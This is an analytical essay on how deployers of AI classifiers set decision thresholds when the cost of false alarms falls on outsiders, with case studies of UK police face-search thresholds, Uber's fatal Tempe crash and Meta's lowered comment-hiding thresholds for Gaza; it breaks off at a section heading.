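# Setting AI risk tolerances when false-positive costs fall on people outside the deployer

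## Thresholds, false alarms and who pays for them

Much AI software sorts cases into two groups. A face-recognition camera compares passers-by with a watchlist, and a bank's monitoring software checks payments for signs of money laundering. The software gives each case a score for how strong the evidence is of a match or of laundering. Somebody has to set the threshold, which is the score above which a case is flagged for action. A flag can lead officers to stop a man in the street or a bank to block a transfer.

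A system that flags people or things can make two kinds of error. It can flag something it is not looking for (a false positive, or false alarm), or fail to flag something it is looking for (a false negative, or miss). For any given system, reducing one error by moving the threshold increases the other, since a lower threshold catches more real cases but also flags more innocent ones. An organisation's risk tolerance is the error rate or amount of expected harm it accepts in advance, and choosing a threshold means choosing a risk tolerance.

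The deployer, the organisation that runs the system and acts on its output, normally sets the threshold. Deployers tend to bear the consequences of their misses. A bank that overlooks a fraud loses money, and a police force that overlooks a suspect has to answer for it. False alarms mostly affect other people, many of them outsiders, who bear the consequences of the error but neither run the system nor have a say in its threshold. The deployer therefore has a reason to set the threshold lower than it would if it bore the consequences of both kinds of error. How much lower can be calculated, starting with how rare the target is.

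### Rare targets and false flags

People often confuse two measures of false alarms. The false-positive rate is the share of innocent cases the system flags. Precision is the share of flags that are correct. When real cases are rare, a system can have a very low false-positive rate and still have very poor precision.

Suppose a system screens 100,000 people, of whom 1 in 1,000 is a real case. It detects 99% of real cases and has a false-positive rate of 1%, so it flags 99 of the 100 real cases and 999 of the 99,900 innocent people. Of its 1,098 flags, 99 are correct, a precision of about 9%. Cutting the false-positive rate to 0.1% would still leave roughly half the flags wrong. If half the population were real cases, the original system would have a precision of 99%.

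The best-known study of this problem in practice, the National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), examined lie-detector tests as a way of finding spies among US government staff. It measured how many innocent people a test flags for each guilty person it catches. That number was about 200 for a workforce with 1 serious security risk in 1,000 and a test set to catch 80% of the guilty, even assuming the test was considerably better than any real polygraph. The base rate, the proportion of guilty people in the population, mattered far more than the threshold or the quality of the test. In a criminal inquiry where half the suspects were guilty, the same test would be right about 81% of the people it flagged, compared with about 0.4% in screening. A vendor's accuracy figure alone is therefore not enough to work out how many bystanders a system will wrongly flag.

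### The cost rule

Low precision does not by itself make a threshold wrong. It may be worth rechecking two hundred harmless suitcases to find one bomb, but judging that requires knowing how much harm false alarms and missed bombs each cause.

Suppose the score is a probability p that the case is real. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. If the deployer acts, it is wrong with probability 1 − p, and the expected cost is (1 − p)F. If it does nothing, the expected cost is pM. Acting is cheaper when (1 − p)F is less than pM, which rearranges to:

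p > F / (F + M)

*The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gave this rule its standard form in machine learning. Strictly, F and M are the extra cost of the wrong decision compared with the right one in the same case. In one of Elkan's examples, a bank decides whether to refuse a card payment. Refusing a legitimate payment annoys the customer, which Elkan prices at $20, and forgoes a 2% fee. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole sum, plus the $20 benefit that Elkan assigns to stopping a fraud. For a $1,000 payment, F is therefore $40 and M is $1,020, so the bank should refuse whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 4%, even though 24 in 25 payments at that level of risk are legitimate. The $20 for annoyance covers only the cost to the bank and leaves out the harm to the customer, who might be stranded at a petrol station.

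Researchers still use the formula more or less unchanged. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) applies it to warnings of possible network intrusions, and *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate?* (2026) applies it to deciding which donated kidneys should be offered outside the normal waiting-list order. The kidney paper counts a miss half as much as a false positive, which puts the threshold at two thirds.

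*A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (Flores, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) proves the rule and sets out most of the assumptions it rests on. The score has to be calibrated, so that three in ten of the cases scored 0.3 turn out to be real. Real cases must be as common in use as they were in the training data. The decisions must also be independent of one another. They are not independent when a team has time to follow up only the fifty highest scores, because capacity then sets the cut-off regardless of the costs. Finally, someone has to have estimated F and M. Deployers who skip that step and tune their system for accuracy are still using the rule, with F equal to M and a threshold of 0.5. Flores and colleagues ran a language model over 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common measure at two of them, appearing in more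 than half the papers. They point out that using accuracy in criminal sentencing treats a wrongful imprisonment as exactly as bad as a wrongful release.

Developers can build the costs of errors into training, by penalising misses more heavily, or apply them afterwards. Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025), in *Misaligned by Design*, compared the two methods on chest X-rays, with a missed pneumonia weighted 99 times as heavily as other errors. They trained one set of models with the weights and another without them, then adjusted the second set's predictions. Judged by the weighted standard, the second method did better, with a loss about 7% lower on average over five runs. Their explanation is that a model must learn both to tell cases apart and to choose what to output, and heavy weights interfere with the first. Under a 99-to-1 weighting, the best output is 0.92 for an X-ray with a 10%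 chance of pneumonia and 0.99 for one with a 50% chance. Because nearly everything scores high, the model gains little by learning the difference. The effect on final diagnoses was smaller, and it was negligible for two of the four lung and heart conditions. Still, the result supports Elkan's 2001 advice, given on other grounds, to train the system on the data as they are and then apply the costs through the threshold. This also has a political advantage, because a threshold is a single number that outsiders can ask about and dispute, and the deployer can change it without retraining anything.

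The rule also treats people's behaviour as fixed, but people may act differently if they know how a system will judge them. *Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) models a designer who announces a rule and individuals who then decide whether to comply with some norm. Their decision depends on how much complying improves their chance of a good result. False alarms reduce that improvement. If the innocent are flagged nearly as often as the guilty, people gain little by complying, so a deployer that wants to deter wrongdoing has a selfish reason to keep false alarms down.

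A deployer that cares only about accuracy may choose a rule that discourages compliance. *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior* (Penn, 2025) gives an example in which the best ordinary threshold leads 81% of people to comply and classifies 78.7% of the population correctly. A perverse rule, which rewards those who look least compliant, lowers compliance to 13% but classifies 80.1% correctly, because a population is easy to classify when so few people comply. Penn and Patty find that other objectives, such as a minimum level of precision, rule this out. These results depend on people knowing the rule and being able to respond to it, and outsiders often cannot.

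### Counting a share of the cost

So far F has meant the whole cost of a false alarm, whoever bears it. Now let the deployer count only part of it. The counted share, k, is the fraction of F that enters the deployer's decision, because the deployer pays it, cares about it or has an obligation to count it. The deployer compares (1 − p)kF with pM, and acts when:

p > kF / (kF + M)

With F = 50 and M = 100 the threshold falls as follows.

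| Counted share k | Threshold | False alarms per real case among flags at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.048 | 20 |
| 0 | 0 | no limit |

The damage comes from cases that score between the two thresholds, 0.048 and 0.33. Flagging someone with a score of 0.1 has an expected false-alarm cost of 45 and saves an expected 10 in misses, a net loss of 35. A deployer with k = 0.1 faces a cost of only 4.5 against the same saving of 10, so it flags the person.

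The threshold is too high, rather than too low, when misses fall on outsiders and false alarms fall on the deployer. If the deployer bears all of F but counts only a tenth of M, the threshold is 50/(50 + 10), or 0.83, so the system raises an alarm only when a real problem is very likely.

But nobody can infer k from a threshold alone. In the example above, a deployer with k = 0.1 would choose 0.048, and so would one that counted every cost in full but believed a miss was twenty times as bad as a false alarm. Better evidence comes from seeing whether the threshold changes when the same errors fall on different people, or from documents in which a deployer lists the costs it considered.

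In recent work, the formal weight most similar to k is in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), which weighs a lender's losses against the burdens on loan applicants. Unlike k, this weight applies to how unfairly the harm falls across two groups, or to how badly the worse-off group does, rather than to the total harm. The paper also follows the effects over time. Using credit-score data, it finds that giving the applicants a very low weight can be a mistake even for the lender. A fairer policy would have cost the lender no more, because some borrowers who got a loan repaid it, raised their scores and came back as better customers. This is encouraging for lending but less so elsewhere, because a stranger whom a camera misidentifies, or a family in another country whose money a bank holds up, does not return to the deployer as a better customer.

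### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee at the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the car's data to reconstruct the seconds before the crash.

According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never identified her as a pedestrian. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and discarded her previous positions at each change, so it could not predict her path. It recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber's engineers had programmed the car to hold back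 from hard braking for one second at that point, while the software checked the hazard and the employee had a chance to take over. Uber told the investigators that it had introduced this delay because of concerns about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently when there was no danger. After the delay, the car sounded an alert and began to plan a gentle slowdown, but it hit her at 39 mph.

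The pause worked like a threshold on a score, since a hazard had to persist for a full second before it counted. Jolting stops would have affected Uber most directly, because its test programme was trying to drive smoothly, while the miss harmed the woman in the road. This is the reverse case, in which a deployer that undercounts M waits too long. The fit is imperfect because needless braking also endangers outsiders in the vehicles behind. In 25 of the fleet's 37 earlier crashes and incidents, another vehicle had run into the back of the test car, though not necessarily because the car had braked needlessly.

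The pause alone did not cause the pedestrian's death. By the time the software recognised the emergency, it could have avoided the collision only by braking harder than Uber allowed. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the employee's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's weak safety procedures, the pedestrian's own impairment and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking to avoid radar interference. In Volvo's simulations, that system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variants.

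Uber then shortened the pause in stages, removed it, and reported no rise in false alarms. The comparison is loose, because by then Uber was testing on a one-mile loop at no more than 25 mph, down from 45. Still, it suggests that the pause, whose risks fell on people outside the company, had prevented fewer false alarms than Uber supposed.

### Why outsiders cannot bargain

Economists call such a cost external because it falls on people other than those whose decision caused it. Arthur Pigou, who made the idea central to welfare economics in 1920, described railway engines whose sparks set fire to nearby woods. The railway ran too many trains because it did not pay for the burnt trees. Pigou's remedy was a tax equal to the damage. In the example above, a charge of 45 for every false alarm would raise the deployer's cost from 5 to the full 50 and return its threshold from 0.048 to 0.33.

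The National Research Council took a similar position on lie detectors, in different terms. It held that an analysis of screening should take society's viewpoint instead of a single agency's and should count the harm to the people tested. Its discussion shows why the choice of viewpoint matters. When a false alarm sidelines an experienced employee, the agency loses someone it has trained. When a false alarm shuts out a job applicant with ordinary skills, the agency loses very little and the applicant bears nearly all the harm. An agency that counted only its own losses would therefore have a lower k for applicants than for staff, and a reason to test applicants more harshly.

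Ronald Coase objected in 1960 that a tax is not always necessary. If the parties can bargain freely and the law is clear about who has which rights, they will strike a deal that leaves both better off and prevents the wasteful act. For the person with the score of 0.1, if k is 0.1 because the deployer itself pays a tenth of the cost of each false alarm, the deployer expects to gain 5.5 by flagging and the person expects to lose about 40. The person could pay the deployer any sum between those two not to flag, and both would be better off. If the law instead required the person's consent, the deployer still would not flag, because buying that consent would cost more than it expects to gain.

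Coase stressed that real bargaining is costly, and for thresholds it is close to impossible. A single threshold applies to everyone the system scores. Each of a million people would gain a little if it went up, but each would rather somebody else paid for the change. Most don't know that a system has scored them, and some never learn that a flag caused what happened to them. Those who live abroad may have no court that will hear them and no contract to enforce. The deployer also faces a problem that Pigou's woodland owners did not. It cannot tell its false alarms from its correct flags, or it would not raise the false ones, and offers of money would not help it do so, because a guilty person would pay at least as much as an innocent one to be left alone. Something other than private bargaining, such as a liability rule, has to make the deployer bear the cost of its false alarms.

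### Residents, users, strangers and enemies

How much of F falls back on the deployer without any such rule depends a good deal on who the outsider is. Residents live under the same government as the deployer. A man whom the police stop because of a false face match has no say in the threshold, but he can complain, sue, talk to a reporter and vote, and each of these makes the force bear some of the harm. Foreign users hold an account with a company in another country. They can appeal under its terms of service or switch to another provider if one exists, but the legislators who regulate the company do not need their votes. Foreign third parties, such as a mother waiting for her son's bank to send his remittance, have no relationship with the deployer at all.

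Enemy civilians are in the worst position. The law of war formally protects them, but the army running the system fears misses that would kill its own soldiers and citizens, so M is large and falls on its own side. Survivors of a mistaken strike can seldom reach anyone who could establish that it was a mistake.

Where people live is only a rough guide to their influence over a deployer. A user in a rich foreign market may have more influence over a company than a poor resident of its home city has over the local police. A low k can have two causes that look alike from outside. The false-positive cost may never reach the deployer, or it may reach a deployer who applies a distance discount, giving the harm less weight because the victim is foreign, far away or a stranger. A complaints office open to foreigners would help with the first cause but might not affect the second.

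## British police: a face-match threshold raised, then lowered

When a doorbell camera films an unknown burglar, British police can search for the face in the Police National Database, which pools records from forces across the UK. An officer submits a still, called the probe image. Software made by the German company Cognitec compares it with about 19 million custody photos, which police take of people they arrest, and scores each photo for similarity. The highest-scoring photos form a candidate list. If the search has a threshold, only photos that score above it go on the list, so the list may be empty.

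Forces run about 25,000 of these searches a month, according to a government *Summary* (2025) of laboratory tests on the software. A trained operator visually compares the candidates with the probe image and passes any apparent match to the investigating officer, who checks it again. The officer is then supposed to find other evidence before acting, because the police treat a match as intelligence, not proof.

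### Who a false match harms

A false match harms someone whose custody photo happens to resemble the person in the probe image, because they may become a suspect in a crime they know nothing about. It doesn't harm the person in the probe image, whom the police have not yet identified. If that person is a burglar, they benefit when the police look for somebody else.

An arrest is enough to put someone in the database. Wilding and Milmo reported in *Hundreds of thousands of innocent people on police databases* that it includes large numbers of people who were never charged with a crime. Forces also search the passport and immigration databases, according to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, and the Crime and Policing Bill opened the way to searching driving licences. Each added database exposes people with no police record to these searches.

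Residents can complain or sue over a false match, but they are unlikely to learn that their face appeared on a candidate list unless police contact them.

### The laboratory test

The best figures on the software's errors are in the National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a study by the UK's measurement institute for the Home Office, the interior ministry. The laboratory photographed 401 volunteers from acting and extras agencies and from teenage police cadets. It mixed one custody-style photo of each volunteer into about 180,000 real custody photos, split evenly between Asian, Black and White men and women. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's own photo in the database and 3,914 without it, so any face the software returned in the second set was wrong.

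With no threshold, the top-ranked candidate was the right person in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches, so the software is very good at finding a face that is in the database. But when the face is not there, a search without a threshold still returns the nearest lookalikes, and the threshold exists to keep those people off the list.

The laboratory's false-positive rate is the share of searches with no true match that return at least one face above the threshold, so a search that returns five wrong faces counts as one false positive.

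| Threshold | True matches found | False-positive rate, all | White | Asian | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

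The rates are grouped by the demographic of the person in the probe image, but most of the faces wrongly returned belong to the same group, so the burden falls on that group too. Only 60 of the volunteers were Black women, so their 9.9% rate has a standard error of 2.6 points. Even so, chance cannot plausibly explain the gap between that rate and the 0.4% for Black men at the same threshold.

The software also performs unequally across ethnic groups at a high threshold. At 0.9, it found 98% of the true matches for Asian subjects, 91% for White subjects and 87% for Black subjects. But the matches it missed put no innocent person under suspicion.

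The laboratory also estimated the demographics of the top-ranked wrong candidates if the people in the probe images had the same demographic mix as the people police arrest. At a threshold of 0.7, Asian men made up 27% of these candidates but only about 7% of the arrests in the calculation. Black women made up 9% of the candidates and 1% of arrests, while White men made up 29% and 69%. The real shares will differ because the test database held equal numbers from each group and the national one does not.

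### What a lower threshold buys

Whether 0.8 is a reasonable setting depends on how often the police search for somebody who isn't in the database. Suppose nine searches in ten are like this. Then 1,000 searches include 100 with a true match to find and 900 without. Applying the laboratory's rates to these numbers gives the extra false matches to expect each time the threshold is lowered.

| Threshold lowered | Extra true matches | Extra searches returning only wrong faces | Wrong results per extra true match |
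|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 to 0.85 | 5.5 | 1.8 | 0.3 |
| 0.85 to 0.80 | 1.6 | 22.5 | 14 |
| 0.80 to 0.75 | 0.5 | 93.6 | about 190 |
| 0.75 to 0.70 | 0.3 | 175.5 | about 590 |

The last two rows are rough, since each depends on a difference of about twenty searches or fewer. All the ratios are also minimums if we count people rather than searches, because one search can return several wrong faces. Still, the first step down clearly recovers most of the missed matches while adding few wrong ones. After that, the number of wrong matches for each extra correct one rises steeply. A force that goes from 0.85 to 0.80 has to think that one more correct lead justifies at least fourteen wrong ones.

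The trade-off also varies by group. Lowering the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8 adds about 0.05 wrong results per extra true match for White subjects, 4 for Black subjects and 24 for Asian subjects. The ratios are higher for Black and Asian subjects because the software already finds nearly all of their true matches at 0.9, so lowering the threshold adds little except errors.

These numbers depend heavily on the assumed share of searches that have a true match. If half of all searches had one, lowering the threshold from 0.85 to 0.80 would add 1.6 wrong results for each extra true match, instead of 14. If only 2% did, it would add 77.

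Police searches differ from the laboratory test in two ways, one a reason to lower the threshold and the other a reason to raise it. The test photos were mostly sharp and well posed, while a real probe image may be a blurred CCTV frame. A true match to a blurred face tends to score lower, so a high threshold will miss more offenders in practice than it did in the test. But the national database is about a hundred times as large as the test database, so a search is more likely to turn up a stranger who looks like the suspect, and any given threshold will produce more false positives.

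### Up, then down again

Police chiefs learned of the problem in September 2024, when an earlier review by the laboratory found that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and anyone aged 40 or under. Their response became public only through internal documents that Wilding and Boffey obtained and reported in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*. The National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates the forces, ordered a higher threshold, and the share of searches that returned a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. At 25,000 searches a month, that would be a fall from 14,000 searches with a potential match to 3,500. Forces complained of getting fewer "investigative leads", and the next month the threshold came back down.

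The council acknowledged in its documents that the higher threshold had greatly reduced the effect of the bias, but it also cited "a significant negative impact on operational effectiveness" and the forces' complaint that "a once effective tactic, returned results of limited benefit".

This reasoning is flawed because the forces counted any search that returned a face as a lead, whether or not the match was correct. The harm from losing three quarters of these leads depends on how many pointed to offenders rather than strangers, which the reported figures don't show. In the laboratory, raising the threshold from 0.8 to 0.9 lost about 7% of the true matches. Blurred photos would make the real loss larger, but many of the lost leads were probably false. To justify the reversal, the chiefs would need to show how many offenders the forces went on to identify at each setting.

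The police seem to have given some weight to the people in the custody photos, since the chiefs raised the threshold before the public knew of the bias. But the forces that lost leads could complain and have the decision reversed within weeks, while the people whose faces came up by mistake did not know about the decision, and neither did the regulator responsible for their data. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), the deputy information commissioner, Emily Keaney, said that the office had heard of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and the police.

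Forces also faced official pressure, all of it to avoid missed matches. Biometric Update's *UK police urged to increase use of FRT* (2025) reported that the police inspectorate for England and Wales had told forces that year to "fully exploit" these searches, and had recommended that they run the available images through the databases before closing any investigation.

The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell Wilding and Boffey the current threshold. The government's *Summary* says the police's operational setting finds over 99% of true matches, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.8 or lower in the laboratory's results. The inspectorate reported on these searches in November 2026. According to CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), a summary of that report by a firm that sells face-comparison software, police ran 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026,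 and 74% returned at least one possible match. This is consistent with a threshold that low, since it is well above even the 56% recorded before the threshold was raised. The mix of searches may also have changed, however.

### Human review as a safeguard

The government's main answer is that people check the results. A Home Office spokesperson told Wilding and Boffey that there is "human involvement in every step of the process" and that nothing further happens until trained officers have carefully reviewed the results.

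This is a serious argument, and under the cost rule it is a claim about F, the cost of a false alarm. If an operator looks at a wrong face and rejects it, the person pictured is not harmed and the police lose a few minutes. The expected harm of a wrong candidate is the harm of becoming a suspect multiplied by the chance that reviewers let the face through. If that chance is small enough, a low threshold could be right even for a force that counted the harm in full.

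The defence depends on how often reviewers make mistakes, and neither the laboratory nor the government has published a figure. The laboratory's study covered only the software and expressly excluded its operators. The inspectorate's figures can be used to estimate roughly how accurate reviewers would have to be. Even if half of the 291,341 searches had a true match, and the software found every one, searches that returned only wrong faces would still make up 24% of the total, or about 70,000 a year. If reviewers approved a wrong face in one in a thousand of these searches, about 70 people a year would come under suspicion by mistake. At one in a hundred, it would be about 700.

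The comparison is also harder than one with a random member of the public, whom an operator will seldom mistake for the suspect. These candidates come from the top of a ranking of 19 million photos, so even the wrong ones resemble the suspect, at least by the software's measure.

As of November 2025, forces had reported no wrongful arrests from searches of the national database, according to the documents that Wilding and Boffey saw. The elected commissioners who oversee the forces still warned of "concerning in-built bias" in a statement through their association, the APCC (2025), and called the lack of evidence of harm in any individual case "more by luck than design".

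### The arrest of Alvi Choudhury

Wilding and Booth, in *Facial recognition error prompts police to arrest Asian man for burglary*, have since described the arrest of Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer of South Asian heritage, at the Southampton home he shares with his parents. Thames Valley Police had run a facial recognition search on footage of a £3,000 burglary in Milton Keynes, a city a hundred miles away that Choudhury had never visited. The software matched the burglar with Choudhury's custody photo. Officers handcuffed him in view of his neighbours and held him for close to ten hours, releasing him at two in the morning.

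Choudhury says the man in the footage looked about 18, had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard, and shared little with him except curly hair. He offered the officers evidence that he had been in work meetings in Southampton on the day of the burglary. He says the officers who came to interview him told him they knew he was not the suspect once they had compared the footage with his picture.

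The force apologised for the distress but denied that the arrest was unlawful or that racial profiling had influenced it. It said the investigating officers had visually assessed the software's match themselves and concluded that Choudhury was the suspect. This weakens the argument for human review as a safeguard, because the check that was supposed to catch the error became the grounds for the arrest. The rules also require other evidence before officers act on a match, and the force mentioned none in its public explanation. In a reply to Choudhury, the force had admitted that the arrest "may have been the result of bias within facial recognition technology". An officer added that there was no need to raise the matter for wider learning, because a strategic review was already under way.

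Choudhury was in the database because of an earlier mistake. In 2021, when he was a student, someone attacked him on a night out and the police arrested him. They let him go without further action but kept his photo. Now they have a second one, and he fears it will lead to more false matches. He sometimes needs security clearance for government work and has to answer questions about his arrests.

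One arrest is not enough to establish how often reviewers fail. Nobody outside the police knows what score Choudhury's photo received, so outsiders can't tell whether the higher threshold would have prevented his arrest. In another case, the month before Wilding and Booth's report, South Wales Police paid damages to a Black man whom officers had wrongfully arrested after a face match and held for 13 hours. Such payments make the deployer pay for some of the harm, but they don't reach people whom officers question and then leave alone, and nobody knows how many of them there are.

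The inspectorate's report is better evidence than any single arrest because it covers both police forces and the National Crime Agency. CaraComp quotes its finding that officers in some cases "placed excessive reliance on potential matches without carrying out sufficient checks". Inspectors also found that forces did not always record their searches and had kept custody photos they should have deleted. The gaps in the records matter most for the threshold, because a force cannot work out its own error rate without recording which candidates reviewers accepted and what happened next. Without those records, its report of no wrongful arrests is weaker evidence than it seems. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Roll*, reported that the privacy regulator had raised a related concern in August, when it urged police to improve their data governance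 as they extend face recognition.

### Who will set the threshold now

In November 2026 the government announced its plans for the law. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) promises an independent watchdog, a legal code of practice that all forces must follow, and independent testing of the technology for bias by age, gender and race. In extreme cases the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force using face recognition, much as a US regulator's order stopped the pharmacy chain Rite Aid from using it in shops. The Home Office's fuller consultation response, *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026), says the watchdog will have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards.

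The announcement does not specify who will set the search threshold or whether the police must publish it. The code of practice could settle both points, but the government has not written it yet. Until then the decision remains with the police, who are held accountable for unsolved burglaries but hear little from the people on the candidate lists.

The government is counting on better software to make the question less pressing. In December 2025 it said that it had bought a replacement for the Cognitec algorithm and would test it in operation early in 2026. By November 2026 the date when forces could start using it had moved to "next year". The Home Office now describes the replacement as highly accurate and without bias. The earlier *Summary* said only that it "can be used at settings with no significant demographic variation in performance". For false positives, that was already true of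 the old algorithm. At a setting of 0.9 it returned no wrong faces for any group, and at 0.85 the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The police tried a stricter setting in 2024 but gave it up within about a month.

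## Meta: removing posts from Gaza at lower confidence

People whom British police wrongly suspect can at least complain to their own government. Most Facebook and Instagram users can't, because they live outside the United States, where Meta, which owns both, is based. In October 2023 Meta lowered the confidence its software needed before hiding comments from part of the Middle East, then reportedly lowered it again for the Palestinian territories alone. Thresholds that differ by population are some of the best available evidence of how a deployer weighs different people's false alarms, though this evidence is hard to interpret.

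### How the software acts on a score

Meta has rules against incitement, harassment, hate speech and graphic violence, and enforces them largely with software called classifiers. A classifier learns from posts that people have already judged, and gives each new post a score for how likely it is to break a particular rule. Meta sets a separate score threshold for each action the software can take. It can delete a post, stop recommending it to people who don't follow its author, or hide a comment, which then drops to the bottom of the thread and appears only if a reader clicks. The thresholds can differ because wrongly deleting a post harms its author more than wrongly hiding a comment does.

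A false alarm here is a harmless post that the software deletes or hides, and a miss is a threat or call to violence that stays up.

### What changed in October 2023

Hamas's attack on Israel on 7 October killed about 1,200 people, and Israel's military response had killed more than 18,000 people in Gaza by mid-December. Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell (2023) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* that hateful comments from the region surged through Instagram after the attack. Meta's managers tightened the automatic filters. When comments kept appearing, especially from the Palestinian territories, the managers tightened the filters again, "but only there".

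A letter that Senator Elizabeth Warren's office sent Meta that December repeats the article's figures. Meta normally hid a comment if its software classified it as breaking the rules with at least 80% confidence. It lowered that threshold to 40% across much of the Middle East, and soon afterwards to 25% for users in the Palestinian territories. Meta was targeting what it calls "hostile speech", which includes harassment and incitement to violence, according to The Markup's *Demoted, Deleted, and Denied* (2024).

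Meta gave a different account to the Oversight Board, a body it set up to review its moderation decisions. According to the Board's summary, Meta lowered the thresholds of four classifiers, which covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying. The change applied to content from Israel and Gaza in all languages and led the software to remove more posts, whereas the Journal's figures concern hidden comments. The Board gave no percentages and mentioned no separate setting for Palestinians. Meta also told Warren in January 2024 that it had lowered the confidence level for automatic action, but the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2024) complained in a follow-up letter that Meta had not acknowledged a lower level for the Palestinian territories.

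The 25% figure therefore depends on the Journal's reporting. Meta does not seem to have disputed it, since a spokesperson gave the paper a reason for the second cut.

The change applied to all languages but did not affect them equally. Meta had acknowledged internally that it wasn't using its Hebrew hostile-speech classifier on Instagram comments, because it had too little data for the system to work properly. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) attributes this detail to the Journal. Without a working classifier, no threshold could have caught hostile comments in Hebrew. 7amleh, a Palestinian digital rights group, told The Intercept that it had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew since the war began.

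### The implied trade-off

Written in terms of odds, the cost rule is that the software should act when p/(1 − p) is greater than kF/M, where k is the counted share of the false-alarm cost F, and M is the cost of a miss. At a threshold of 80% the odds are 4, so Meta was treating a wrongly hidden comment as four times as bad as a hateful one left up. At 25% the odds are one third, so Meta was treating a hateful comment left up as three times as bad as a wrongly hidden one.

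| Threshold | Weight of a false alarm relative to a miss | Harmless comments hidden per violating one, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 0.25 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 1.5 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 3 |

For Palestinians, the two cuts together reduced the weight of a false alarm to a twelfth of its normal level. The first cut only halved the threshold, but it reduced that weight by a factor of six, and it also applied to Israelis, Lebanese and Egyptians. The second cut applied only to Palestinians and reduced the weight by a further factor of two.

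If the scores were calibrated, most of the comments the second cut added were harmless. Of a thousand comments with scores spread evenly between 25% and 40%, about 325 would have broken the rules and 675 would not have.

### Why the figures do not prove a discount

A twelvefold drop in kF/M can come from one or more of its parts. Meta might have cared a twelfth as much about false alarms in Gaza as it did elsewhere. It might have given them the same weight but believed that a hateful comment did twelve times as much damage in a war. Or it might have thought misses were four times as harmful and given false alarms a third of the weight. All three produce a threshold of 25%. Experiments can test whether people generally discount distant victims, but they can't show which of these happened at Meta.

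Some evidence suggests that Meta was not simply giving less weight to harm to foreigners. According to the passage that Warren's office quoted, Meta had used similar emergency measures before, in wars and potential genocides but also after the riot at the US Capitol in January 2021, so it had not reserved aggressive filtering for people abroad. However, how far Meta lowered its thresholds after the riot is not public.

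Meta also had reason to fear missing harmful posts abroad, because posts it left up in Myanmar had harmed people there. In 2017 the army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, a Muslim minority, into Bangladesh after anti-Rohingya hatred had spread on Facebook for years. The company had few reviewers who could read Burmese. UN investigators called its response slow and ineffective, and in 2018 Facebook conceded that it had not done enough to stop people using the site to incite violence. Amnesty International argued in 2022 that Meta owed the Rohingya reparations. The Columbia Journalism Review notes that Meta has since refined its algorithms to detect incitement better. Meta neglected people in Myanmar by removing too little, so a low threshold for removing posts in a foreign war does not by itself show indifference to the people there.

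Misses also carried risks for Meta itself, apart from any harm they did to others. The EU's Digital Services Act had just come into force, with fines of up to 6% of annual revenue, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Meta removes 795,000 posts after EU rebuke on Hamas content*. The Act also lets users in the EU contest removals, but this doesn't help people commenting from Gaza. Israel's Cyber Unit, which asks platforms to take down posts without a court order, had sent 9,500 requests by mid-November, nearly 60% of them to Meta. The people whose harmless comments disappeared had support from 7amleh, some Muslim employees of Meta who protested on an internal forum, and eventually Warren.

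Meta gave a different reason for the second cut. Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war* reports that a spokesperson told the Journal that more Palestinian comments broke the rules, so Meta had to lower the threshold to match its results elsewhere. This argument fails if the scores are calibrated, because a comment scored 30% is then equally likely to break the rules wherever its author lives. If a region produces more violations, more of its comments will score highly, and the software will hide more of them without any change to the threshold. By aiming for the same results everywhere, Meta equalised what readers saw without controlling where the false alarms fell. That could still make sense if each hateful comment does more harm when there are already many of them.

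The argument would also work if the classifier scored Palestinian comments too low, so that a comment scored at 25% there was as likely to be hateful as one scored at 40% in Egypt. An audit that Meta commissioned from the consultancy BSR had found in 2022 that Meta's Arabic classifiers were "likely less accurate for Palestinian Arabic" than for other dialects. But an inaccurate classifier can just as easily score harmless comments too high. The Intercept found hidden comments that contained only Palestinian flags. Meta's spokesperson said the company hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules, and denied applying a different standard to it. Lowering the threshold would hide more harmless comments, so retraining the classifier would be a better remedy.

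### Two videos the Oversight Board restored

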